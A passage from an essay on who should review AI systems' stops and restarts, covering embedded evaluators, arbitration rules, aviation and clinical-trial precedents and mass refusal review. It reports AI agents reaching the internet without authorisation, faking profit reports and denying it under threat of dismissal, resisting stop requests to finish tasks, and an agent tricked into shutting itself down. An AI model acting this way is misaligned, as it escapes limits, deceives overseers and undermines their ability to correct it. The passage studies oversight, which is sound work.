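thezvi welcomes the work and the choice of organisations, but argues that it falls well short of Altman's promise. None of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which is close to what someone confirming a stop would need to know. Researchers quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also object that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over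 time.

The rules on talking to employees could matter most in a disputed stop. Apollo can ask to speak to more people, but if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, it must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. These rules might make an engineer who knew why an alarm had failed to stop a training run hesitate to come forward.

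Employees had another reason to hesitate. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety, for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, an operator that cannot dismiss its reviewer may still be able to dismiss employees who give the reviewer information, so the third question applies to them too.

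*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which the AI governance research centre GovAI published before any of these terms became public, recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a concern. METR's placement at Anthropic comes closer to this than OpenAI's short pilots do. Escalation is the weakest part of both, because an evaluator who finds that a company has restarted too early can only complain to the company or tell the public.

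### Giving an outsider the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose to fill that gap with a team of supervisors inside each laboratory. The team would have an employee's access, but also its own funding and the authority to halt certain actions. The laboratories would all pay into one fund run by an independent body, so that no company paid its own supervisors directly.

A concern would go first to a named senior person at the laboratory, then to its board, and then to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. If this failed, the supervisor could stop the laboratory from starting a training run above a set amount of computing power, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and the company could not dismiss them.

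This proposal does better on all five questions than any current arrangement. But it would create a new case of self-confirmation if supervisors ruled on their own stops. Rosenbacke and colleagues partly deal with this by letting only the independent body extend an emergency stop.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would start with contracts, because laboratories could sign them without waiting for a new law. New York's banks did something similar before the United States had a central bank. Their clearing house examined member banks when rumours spread, published its findings, and suspended or expelled those that failed. But a laboratory facing an expensive stop could withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere, so they think the arrangement would eventually need a law. A company could also sign a contract with thresholds too high ever to be reached.

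A contract can also make a failed test trigger a pause, so that no one has to order it. In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett described several schemes in which AI developers would pause after a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities. In one version, a single auditor would test the models of several developers, who would all agree beforehand to pause if any model failed. This would reduce a company's fear that rivals would overtake it, but it would also put the auditor under great pressure, since one failed test would stop work at every client at once. Alaga and Schuett recognised that such agreements might break competition law. Rosenbacke and colleagues address the same concern about rivals by suggesting that stops on training and release take effect only after a set number of laboratories have signed.

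Sawaf's external judgment layer would work much faster than any of these people. This separate system would sit between the AI system and its users, receiving every request before the AI system does and every answer or action before it takes effect. The layer would apply rules written by governments, and the operator could not build, host or maintain it. Outside authorities could inspect its decisions without relying on the operator's word.

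At the bank, such a layer could sit between the agent and the payment network and block a faulty payment within the seconds available. But this would be control in Manheim and Homewood's terms, so someone would still have to review the layer's stops afterwards. If the layer were an AI model, it might also make some of the same errors as the agent.

The layer would help less with stops inside an AI company. A training run has no ordinary users, so it is unclear where the layer would have been placed when OpenAI's agent reached the internet in September. Sawaf argues for the design on structural grounds and leaves testing to later work.

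California's proposals concentrate on who chooses the reviewer. In November 2026, a panel of four experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state license auditors of AI systems and revoke the licences of those that lacked independence or technical expertise. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel also asked the state to consider assigning auditors to companies instead of letting companies hire them. The panel also recommended protecting contractors and former employees who report problems, and giving state officials an emergency shutdown power.

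These are recommendations, and legislators would have to turn them into law. Officials would then assign auditors, and licensing would let the state remove a bad one. The panel still seems to expect companies to pay auditors' fees, and it proposes a surcharge on those fees to fund public computing. An auditor whom the company cannot choose has less reason to please it, even if the company pays the bill. A pooled fund like the one that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would remove the remaining financial link.

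### Boeing and Credit Suisse

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a regulator can keep its legal powers and lose its independent view. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was a public body that Boeing could not dismiss, and it could ground the plane, as it did in March 2019 after the second of two crashes that killed 346 people in total. But the FAA had let Boeing check much of its own aircraft, and many of the people who did the checking were Boeing employees.

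An AI supervisor could end up in the same position if it accepted a company's own test results because it lacked the staff to repeat them. The five questions therefore apply to whoever does the checking as well as to whoever signs the decision. A supervisor can safely delegate some work if it repeats a sample that the company cannot predict.

Credit Suisse failed despite having a much stronger supervisor. The Swiss financial supervisor, FINMA, had broad powers, used many of them and raised concerns about the bank for years. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA said afterwards that it needed stronger powers.

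These accounts imply different remedies. If FINMA's powers were too weak, a supervisor of AI companies needs stronger ones. If FINMA was reluctant to use the powers it had, stronger ones might make the problem worse, because a supervisor may hesitate longer when a stop would do more harm. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a supervisor to use smaller steps routinely, and want somebody else to review a record of its decisions *not* to act. That record would help to find cases where the supervisor should have ordered a stop.

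The two cases show that a reviewer needs both its own view of the facts and the will to act on it. Neither proves that the same design would succeed or fail for AI. Rosenbacke and colleagues chose them as illustrations, and a list of famous failures leaves out the crashes and bank collapses that supervisors prevented.

### Expertise, secrets and capture

Outsiders may not know enough to overrule the people who built a system. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell argues that six people cannot audit a leading AI laboratory. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of experience behind them. Employee-level access also gives the six researchers as many documents to read as an employee has, and Krell expects them to miss whatever they don't have time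 to read. The July investigators had this problem at OpenAI and had to give much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than human researchers'.

This is a strong argument against treating a small team's silence as proof that a company is safe. It matters less when reviewing a single stop, because the question is narrower. To decide whether OpenAI could restart training in October, a reviewer would have had to establish how the agent reached the internet, whether the repair closed that route and whether similar routes remained open. That takes skill, but not a complete understanding of the company. The reviewer could also question the company's engineers without letting them decide. Sawaf similarly accepts that serious oversight needs a view inside the system but denies that only insiders can have it.

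The companies mainly worry that outsiders will take secrets to rivals. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that the companies were discussing whether employees should observe embedded teams, and whether to bar evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The ban on working at two laboratories seems a small concession in return for access, but if observers were present, employees could speak less frankly because a colleague would be listening.

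Secrecy and safety can conflict. In November METR published a report on how fast Anthropic was developing AI, based on internal data and interviews. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as admitting that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR. OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Publishing an unrepaired security hole would help attackers.

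But these are reasons to limit what a reviewer publishes, not what it sees. A reviewer could read everything relevant to a stop, then publish its ruling, its main reasons and a note of what it left out. METR's right to comment on Anthropic's redactions lets it tell readers when a gap affects the conclusion. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo is weaker on this point. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, so Apollo may never see evidence that would have changed its conclusion.

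A reviewer who sees everything may still become too friendly with the company. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. Jobs and acquisition offers are another source of pressure. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became one of its assessors. Goodfire reportedly declined, which counts in its favour, but few reviewers could ignore the possibility of such an offer.

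The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of AI evaluators, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that its check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting work and pending job offers. He imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the AI company under review and offers him a job at four times his salary during the evaluation. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under review, but it does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling them.

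Tighter rules could close most of these gaps. Rosenbacke and colleagues would require fixed terms, declared interests and a waiting period before anyone moves between the supervisor's team and the laboratory. OpenAI's protocols for its assessors also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But such rules would shrink an already small pool of qualified reviewers, many of whom have worked for an AI company or will want to.

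An evaluator's hope of future access is harder to regulate. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with it, because an evaluator who wants another invitation has a reason to be lenient even if nobody mentions one. Disclosure would achieve little, since every evaluator has the same interest. The company loses this influence only if someone else chooses the next evaluator, which is why California's idea of assigning auditors is important. Officials who assign the work would gain some of the same influence. An auditor might then avoid criticising a shutdown that the government had ordered, so in those cases someone outside the government would have to assign the auditor.

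## Rules for arbitrating a disputed stop

Even an independent reviewer can reach a bad result if nobody has agreed beforehand how the review will work. Suppose the bank's agent halts an entire payment run because the payment file looks corrupted. The head of payments thinks it is a false alarm, and a fraud analyst disagrees. If they haven't already settled how long a review may take and whether payments go out in the meantime, each will favour the procedure that helps their own side.

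*Arbitration* is review of a disputed stop by someone outside both the AI system and its operator, under rules fixed beforehand. The ruling may bind the operator or only advise it. AI law has few such rules. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to suspend them when they have reason to think there is a risk. But as Perez points out, it does not specify who may order a suspension, what evidence they need, or when operation may resume. Anthropic made a similar complaint about the US order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

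### What the rules have to settle

The table lists the main rules, the choices for each, and one possible version for the bank.

| Rule | Main choices | One version for the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Who may bring a dispute | The operator; people the stop affects; employees and outside evaluators; the AI system | Any employee, and any customer whose payment is late |
| Interim effect (whether the stop stays in force during the review) | It stays, lapses, or stays in part | The halt stays for five days, then the reviewer decides whether it continues |
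| Burden of proof | On whoever wants to end the stop, or on whoever wants to keep it | On the first at the start, on the second later |
| Standard of proof | Some evidence; more likely than not; clear and convincing evidence | Depends on how much each kind of mistake would cost |
| Deadline | A fixed number of days; regular reviews; none | Five days for an interim ruling, 20 for the final one |
| Outcomes | Uphold, narrow or lift the stop | All three |
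| Restart conditions | None; a repair; a repair that an outsider has tested; a restart in stages | A tested repair, then small payments first |
| Reasons | Publish in full, publish a summary, or keep private | A summary for customers, the full ruling for the bank's supervisor |

The first rule matters because the people who notice a problem often have no power to act on it. Perez gives the example of US chemical plants, where the law leaves emergency shutdowns to qualified operators and lets other employees only refuse work they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, the state required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge order one. An AI company could similarly let many people ask for a review but only a few stop or restart the system.

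The right to request arbitration should also cover cases where a system should have stopped but didn't. If only the operator can bring a dispute, nobody will challenge its decision to keep a faulty system running. A broad right invites frivolous complaints, but the rules can deter these without limiting who may complain. London's railway byelaws, for example, let anyone use an emergency alarm and fine those who do so without reasonable cause.

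### Whether stopping is always the safe choice

One common view is that a stopped system can do no further harm, so anyone should be free to stop it and only a restart should need outside approval. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite quarantine, in which ships waited outside a harbour because checking them was slower than sailing. This reasoning works well for a withheld release or a paused training run. The company loses time and money and the public waits longer for any benefits, but the work can usually resume where it left off.

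It works less well for systems that are already acting in the world. Even an escalator needs a gradual "glide stop" for ordinary halts, because an abrupt stop can injure riders. A chemical plant is more dangerous to stop because it holds hot, pressurised or reacting material. As Perez explains, cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or toxic release that the operators wanted to prevent. In many plants a power failure moves the process to a safe state, but only because engineers designed it to. US law accordingly allows for an orderly wind-down even when a court closes a workplace because of imminent danger.

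AI agents have a similar problem. A halted agent leaves behind tasks it has scheduled and instructions it has sent. If the bank's agent halts after debiting 5,000 customers but before crediting the people they are paying, the money is in neither account, and someone still has to finish or reverse those payments. Under the EU AI Act, a stop should bring a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez notes that the Act does not define a safe state.

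A stop can also take a useful system away from people who need it. A small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure providers lost access to Mythos 5 when Anthropic withdrew it from everyone. Sometimes the attack consists of getting the system to stop. Perez describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

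An outsider should therefore be able to review the stop as well as the restart, and operators should work out beforehand how to stop safely. A stop should not need approval in advance, because that requirement would make it useless in an emergency. Reviewing only restarts may also let a wrongful stop escape review. An operator that benefits from a stop, as the bank may when it blocks doubtful payments, has no reason to ask for a restart.

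### How long to keep a stop during review

Until a reviewer decides whether a stop was right, they also have to decide whether it stays in force. A sensible rule is to keep the stop while the expected harm from resuming exceeds the expected loss from waiting for the review.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the agent was right to halt the payment run, in which case resuming would lose $5 million. If the halt was unjustified, each day of it costs $50,000.

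- Expected harm of resuming now: 0.2 × $5 million = $1 million
- Expected cost of each day's wait: 0.8 × $50,000 = $40,000
- Longest review worth waiting for: $1 million ÷ $40,000 = 25 days

In general, if *p* is the chance that the stop is justified, *L* the loss from resuming when it is, and *c* the daily cost of an unjustified stop, then:

Longest review worth waiting for = (*p* × *L*) ÷ ((1 − *p*) × *c*)

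The halt is probably a mistake, but keeping it for more than three weeks makes sense because resuming wrongly would be a hundred times as bad as a day's unnecessary delay. The result changes a lot with the inputs, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Expected harm the review can prevent | Expected cost of a day's wait | Longest review worth waiting for |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000,000 | $40,000 | 25 days |
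| 5% chance that the halt is justified | $250,000 | $47,500 | About 5 days |
| 50% chance that the halt is justified | $2,500,000 | $25,000 | 100 days |
| Loss from resuming is $1 million | $200,000 | $40,000 | 5 days |
| An unjustified halt costs $200,000 a day | $1,000,000 | $160,000 | About 6 days |
| The reviewer wrongly lifts one in five justified halts | $800,000 | $40,000 | 20 days |

Except in the last row, the calculation assumes that the review settles the question. It also assumes that the whole loss would occur as soon as payments resumed, that none of it could be recovered, and that a justified halt costs nothing to maintain because the payments should not have gone out. Finally, it assumes that every day of delay costs the same, but late payments probably become more harmful with time, as rents fall due and suppliers run short of cash. If the daily cost of an unjustified halt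 rises from $50,000 to $200,000 after the fifth day, the limit falls from 25 days to ten.

The 25-day limit applies to the time the review still needs, so it does not set a date for the halt to lapse. On day 24, the bank cannot recover what it has already lost, and waiting one more day for an answer still costs little compared with risking $5 million. But a reviewer who is always one day from finishing could use this argument to extend the halt indefinitely. A fixed deadline prevents that, especially if someone other than the reviewer must approve any extension.

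The bank can often do better than either choice. Suppose that small payments account for 60 per cent of the cost of delay but only 5 per cent of the possible loss. Releasing them adds $50,000 of expected harm and saves $24,000 a day, so it is worthwhile if the review takes more than about two days.

The operator should not supply the numbers alone. A head of payments who wants to restart could put the chance of a real fault at 2 per cent, which would shorten the longest worthwhile review to two days. He could also count the bank's costs but not its customers', which would understate the cost of a long halt.

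For the most powerful AI systems, nobody can estimate the inputs well enough for the formula to settle the matter. Suppose a pause costs an AI company $10 million a day and restarting might cause $100 billion of harm. If the chance of that harm is one in a thousand, a review is worth a pause of about ten days, but if it is one in a hundred, it is worth about a hundred days. The available evidence isn't good enough to distinguish reliably between those two chances, so the outcome depends mostly on who has to prove what.

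### Burden and standard of proof

Courts in civil cases usually ask which side is more likely to be right. Under that standard, a reviewer who thought there was a 20 per cent chance of a real fault would restart the payment run, even though a restart has the higher expected cost. The same problem arises with the final ruling. Suppose the review is inconclusive and a full repair would take another ten days. Keeping the halt costs $500,000 if it was unjustified, while restarting costs $5 million if it was justified. The expected costs are equal when the chance of a real fault is about 9 per cent, so the bank should wait for the repair if the chance is higher than that.

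The standard should therefore depend on how much harm each mistake would do. US courts take a related approach when deciding how much procedure a person should get before the government takes something away. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), they weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards against it, and the government's interest.

The burden of proof can shift during a dispute. In the first hours after a halt, hardly anyone knows the facts, so it is reasonable to ask whoever wants to restart the system to explain why that is safe. After several weeks, those who want to keep the halt have had time to investigate and should have evidence to support it. This shift would be unfair if the operator held all the evidence. For example, an outside evaluator could not prove that OpenAI's systems were still unsafe without seeing the logs. The operator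 should therefore have to hand over the records throughout the dispute, and the stop should stay in force while it refuses.

### Aviation emergency orders

Since 2000, US aviation law has separated the interim decision on a disputed stop from the final one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke a pilot's certificate immediately if it finds an emergency. The pilot can then appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate federal agency. According to the NTSB's *Practice and procedures*, no administrative body could review the FAA's emergency findings until a law of April 2000 gave the Board that power.

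The time limits below come from the NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, except the limit on the FAA's reply, which appears in the text of the rule on the legal website FindLaw.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| The pilot surrenders the certificate | As the order instructs, before any review |
| The pilot challenges the finding of an emergency | Within 2 days of receiving the order |
| The FAA replies | Within 2 days of receiving the challenge |
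| The NTSB decides whether there is an emergency | Within 5 days |
| The pilot appeals against the order itself | Within 10 days of the order |
| The judge completes the hearing on that appeal | Within 30 days |

The five-day decision concerns only whether the order should apply immediately. A judge makes it on the documents, without a hearing, and the pilot cannot appeal to the full Board. The NTSB explained that it could hardly fit several layers of review into five days. The full hearing decides whether the FAA was right. Pilots who want more time to prepare can waive the fast timetable.

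Arbitrators of AI stops could copy much of this. At the bank, waiting five days for an interim ruling would cost an expected $200,000, well below the $1 million the ruling might save. A 30-day hearing with the halt in force throughout would cost $1.2 million, more than the review is worth. So the bank needs either the early ruling or a faster hearing. The waiver is also useful because it lets the party that suffers from a stop trade speed for a better-prepared case. But an AI stop may hurt customers more than it hurts the operator, so the operator alone should not be able to waive the deadline.

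The judge's starting assumption is harder to transfer. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the judge assumed that the FAA's factual allegations were true and asked only whether they justified immediate action. This assumption makes a five-day ruling feasible, and it is tolerable when the allegations come from a public agency that has investigated, but it would be risky if they came from the AI system. If the bank's agent halted the run over an error it had invented, a judge who assumed the error was real would uphold the halt. The assumption should therefore cover only allegations that rest on independent records.

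AI incidents may also take longer to understand than a pilot's conduct. OpenAI took about two months to understand what its agents' unauthorised traffic meant, so a 30-day hearing in June 2026 might have cleared the system. Short deadlines are safer if new evidence can reopen a case. The procedure also starts only after the FAA has issued an order, so it provides no way to complain that the FAA should have grounded someone.

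Not every US transport agency separates the two roles this way. J. J. Keller's *Petitions for review of emergency orders* reproduces a rule under which the agency's Chief Safety Officer decides a petition within 30 days if nobody requests a hearing. That ruling is the agency's final decision, so the operator gets an answer by a deadline, but nobody outside the agency decides the petition.

### Data monitoring committees

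Researchers sometimes have to decide whether to stop a clinical trial early because a new drug is harming patients or is working so well that withholding it from the others would be wrong. The sponsor, which is the company or agency that runs the trial, has a stake in the decision. It often appoints a data monitoring committee, a group of experts who review the results as they come in and advise whether to continue, change or stop the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) describes how the agency thinks such committees should work.

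In 1967, advisers to the US National Institutes of Health formalized the idea by recommending that outside experts monitor large clinical trials. According to the FDA, they thought people closely involved in designing and running a trial might not be fully objective about early signs of trouble.

The committee's main protection is control over information. In many trials, neither patients nor doctors know who is receiving the new treatment, and the committee may be the only group that sees interim results broken down by treatment. If the sponsor then wants to change the trial's size or the outcome it measures, nobody can accuse it of reacting to bad early figures. The FDA says that seeing those figures would inevitably affect the sponsor's decision.

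The committee reviews the data on a regular schedule during the trial rather than by a statutory deadline. For short trials with serious safety concerns, the FDA suggests that planned pauses could let the committee review the results before the next group of patients enrols. An AI company could similarly plan a pause before it gives an agent more users or wider permissions. No one would then have to order the pause in a crisis, and the plan would already allow for the delay.

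The FDA recommends data monitoring committees mainly for trials that compare rates of death or serious illness, and for trials that are large or long or involve vulnerable patients. It does not think most trials need one, because committees add cost and complexity. US regulations require them only for emergency research in which patients cannot consent. AI companies could similarly use independent review for restarting a powerful model but not for retrying a routine task.

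The sponsor of a clinical trial usually appoints the members of the data monitoring committee and can reject their advice. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Proposes Rule to Update Clinical Trial Data Monitoring* (2024) confirms that the sponsor decides whether to end a trial. It adds that the FDA wants sponsors to report every safety-related recommendation from a committee, which would make it harder to ignore one quietly. The FDA made that request in *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which was still a draft in July 2026.

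Keeping results from the operator is also much harder with AI. A drug company can do without interim results for a year, but an AI company has to watch its system to run it. However, it does not need to know in advance what test the system must pass before a restart. If OpenAI's assessors had kept some of their escape tests secret until the company declared its repairs finished, engineers could not have fixed only the escape routes they knew would be tested.

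### Outcomes, restart conditions and reasons

A reviewer who can only uphold or lift a stop will sometimes have to choose between two bad results, so the power to narrow it is often more useful. If the fault affects only international payments, for example, the bank can release the domestic ones. Perez distinguishes hard stops, which revoke a system's identity and authorisations altogether, from soft stops, which take away permissions or access to tools. An agent that can no longer send money could still help employees trace the missing payments.

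Narrowing a stop works only if the operator can shut down one part of the system without shutting down the rest. Anthropic could not do this in June 2026, so an order limited to foreign nationals became a total shutdown. An operator that builds separate controls for different users, tools and tasks gives a later reviewer more options.

Restart conditions need as much care as the ruling. Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow a practice from medicine, in which researchers write down before a trial what will count as success, because otherwise the pass mark tends to move to wherever the result lands. OpenAI's condition for resuming training did not say how many new weaknesses, or how serious, would have delayed the restart. A stricter version for the bank might require that:

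- someone outside the payments team has reproduced the fault and shown that the repair prevents it;
- the bank has completed or reversed every payment that the halt interrupted;
- the agent has handled a day of small payments without the fault returning.

The last condition makes the restart gradual. Perez notes that current AI law almost entirely neglects staged reopenings like that of Fable 5.

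Published reasons let other people check whether similar cases get similar treatment, and they give the losing side something specific to appeal against. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every override of a stop be recorded and published, with the name of the person responsible and the reason. Where details have to stay private, an organisation could keep the content of a decision secret, but it would have to disclose that the decision exists, why it is withholding the content and for how long.

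### Whether review keeps pace with development

Deadlines do little good if the next version of a system arrives before reviewers finish reviewing the last one. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies publish two figures for each new generation of their most advanced models. *Time to build* runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. *Time to check* is how long an independent team with full access takes to complete a review whose scope it set in advance. The review covers what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

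The second figure measures checking rather than understanding, because a review can have a defined end, while nobody may ever fully understand the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues also caution against treating the comparison as a safety score, because a review's length doesn't determine its quality and checking need not take less time than training. They worry about *review debt*, which builds up when a company trains or releases a new generation before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the previous one.

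The bank would build up review debt if it retrained its agent every month and each version took six weeks to review. After a year it would have released 12 versions and finished reviewing eight. It could hire more reviewers or release new versions less often, but just setting a shorter deadline would not help. OpenAI may have had some review debt when it resumed training in October, because METR and Redwood Research had not verified its earlier patches.

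To turn the figures into a limit, each company would publish in advance what it must complete before its next major step. This might include particular tests, a review of serious incidents, and a decision to resolve or openly accept each known uncertainty. A company could publish such a rule on its own, but under Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal, the rule would become binding only through a contract between laboratories.

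They expect companies to manipulate both figures. A company could start the first clock late, or define the review so narrowly that it finishes early. They therefore propose that an outside supervisor keep the clocks, record each stage of development separately, and hold the raw logs. Until such a supervisor exists, companies would keep their own clocks and publish their definitions. This would still be self-confirmation, but outsiders could notice if a definition changed.

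The two figures describe whole generations of models, so they would not show whether a particular dispute took too long. To show that, an arbitrator could also publish the time from each stop to the ruling and from the first warning sign to an adequate assessment.

### Hearing the AI system without letting it judge

An AI system that has halted may know things that nobody else does. An arbitrator could hear its account without letting it decide the dispute, as courts do with people who have a stake in a case.

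Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, work out what such a hearing could look like under US law. They consider hypothetical future systems that qualify as persons, and do not think today's language models do. They argue that giving such systems rights would not prevent people from switching off a dangerous one, because switching a system off differs from deleting it. If the operator saves the system's weights (the numbers that training produced) and its current state, it can resume later. On this view, suspension does not end the system's existence but limits its liberty, which the law often allows for public safety, as with quarantine.

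Under Alexander and Simon's procedure, a specialised AI that is not itself a person would monitor other AIs and temporarily disable any that showed published signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to reactivate the system. Since a suspended system can't speak, it would have a representative, either chosen by the system in advance or appointed by the board. If the board kept it suspended, others would review the case at regular intervals, and the government might have to justify each extension. Alexander and Simon point out that without those reviews, a temporary suspension could become permanent and amount to deletion.

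They also claim that the promise of a fair review and a possible return improves safety, because a system that believes it has less to lose from being switched off may be less inclined to resist. This depends on the system caring about its own survival and believing the promise. It does less to explain the failures to stop that Biyani and colleagues found, where some models prioritized an unfinished task over stopping.

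The most controversial part is suspending a system for what it might do. Alexander and Simon point to precedents such as no-fly lists, but they accept that these are disputed too. The AI members of their board also might not be independent. If they shared the suspended system's training, they might share its errors or have an interest in lenient treatment for systems like themselves. The rules could exclude AIs closely related to the suspended system, as courts exclude the relatives of a party.

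The bank's agent can give useful evidence even if it has no rights. It can explain why it halted the run, but the reviewer should check its account against the payment network's log. Perez describes an experiment in which AI agents doing financial work faked profit reports when faced with dismissal, overwrote the original data and denied it when questioned. He adds that such experiments are artificial and do not show how often this happens in practice.

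The bank can also consider the agent's reasons without switching it back on. If the agent has to save its reasons and the data behind them before it halts, the reviewer can read them while the agent has no access to payments. Someone then has to argue the agent's side. The head of payments shouldn't do this because he wants to restart. The fraud analyst who agrees with the halt would be a better choice, provided the head of payments can't penalise her for it.

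## Reviewing refusals made in large numbers

When the bank's agent halts a whole payment run, an arbitrator can hear the dispute and publish a ruling. The agent also refuses 10,000 single payments a day, which is too many for hearings. Even at 15 minutes per refusal, outside reviewers would need 2,500 hours to get through one day's refusals. Most refusals will therefore stand without outside review, and somebody has to choose which ones to review.

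The bank could review the refusals that customers challenge, review a random sample, or have a person approve the most serious refusals before they take effect. The table assumes that each review takes 15 minutes, customers appeal 2 per cent of refusals, the sample is 300 refusals a month, and 1 per cent of refusals need prior approval.

| Design | Refusals a person examines each day | Daily work | What it misses |
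|---|---|---|---|
| Review on appeal | 200 | 50 hours | Wrong refusals that nobody challenges |
| Random sample | 10 | 2.5 hours | Almost every individual customer |
| Prior approval for grave refusals | 100 | 25 hours | Errors in all the other refusals |

### Appeals and surges

Fifty hours of appeals a day would take about seven reviewers working seven hours each. A bank can afford that, and the reviewers would spend their time on refusals that matter to someone.

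But appeals may not arrive evenly. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent refuse most rent payments on the first of the month, and appeals rise tenfold to 2,000. The reviewers would receive 500 hours of work in a single day. Seven reviewers would never catch up, because the usual 200 appeals a day would fill their time. Ten reviewers would have 20 spare hours a day and would need about three weeks to clear the backlog, by which time the rent would be late.

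If the bank hired enough reviewers for the worst day, most of them would have little to do on other days. The bank would spend less by taking appeals in order of deadline instead of arrival and looking for a common cause. If the first 20 rent appeals all trace back to the update, a reviewer can rule on the update once and release the similar payments together. A few fraudulent payments might get through with them, so the bank should still check large payments individually.

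### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, had a surge of this kind on December 20, 2025, when a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but occasionally request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer. Fortune (2025) reported that some stopped in the middle of intersections, where other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo eventually suspended the service.

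City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the area, so some must have stopped more than once. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and one ambulance was delayed for 40 minutes. A city employee who called Waymo's hotline for emergency services spent 53 minutes on hold.

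Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. One assistant for every 43 cars may be enough when cars need help at different times, but in a blackout hundreds of cars meet the same problem at once, as copies of one AI agent would. An operator that staffs for the average number of requests will have too few reviewers in an emergency.

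Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of confirmations its cars request. It can now send outage information to its whole fleet, so the cars don't need to contact an assistant at every traffic light that is out. This is sensible if the assistants would nearly always have given the same answer, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions, when a car may be more likely to misjudge the road.

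Waymo's assistants work for the company and advise a car before it moves, and the car can reject their advice, so they are not independent reviewers. But the queue would have been just as long if an outside body had employed them.

### Halts that name what is missing

Some halts don't need a reviewer, because the agent only lacks a piece of information. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that an agent should pause when a specific condition for its next step is unmet and record what is missing. The agent would then ask the user, run one limited check, or hand the task to a person.

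The bank's agent could ask a customer for a missing digit in an account number. If it couldn't tell whether an earlier payment had gone through, it could query the payment network once. Only unauthorised payments and failed checks would go into the queue for a person to review.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this in 144 scenarios with seven model families, using software that enforced the pauses while the agent ran. The software blocked between 87.5 and 91 per cent of hazardous actions, and between 75 and 92 per cent of the authorised scenarios remained usable. They call the evaluation preliminary. At the lower end of usability, the software would disrupt a quarter of legitimate tasks, so an agent with thousands of tasks a day would wrongly halt a great many of them.

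Developers may also have little reason to train agents to pause when they should. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite earlier work showing that tests of web agents give zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. A company that wants a high score would train its agent to continue instead of abstaining.

### European law on automated refusals

The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, limits self-confirmation on online platforms such as social networks. A user whose post a platform has removed can complain to the platform. Under Article 20(6), which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, qualified staff must supervise the decision on that complaint, and the platform may not make it "solely on the basis of automated means". So a filter that removes a post cannot also be the only check on that removal. But the staff work for the platform,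 so Article 20 restricts self-confirmation by the system but not by the operator. The article also sets no minimum for how closely staff must examine a complaint, so it does not rule out rubber-stamping.

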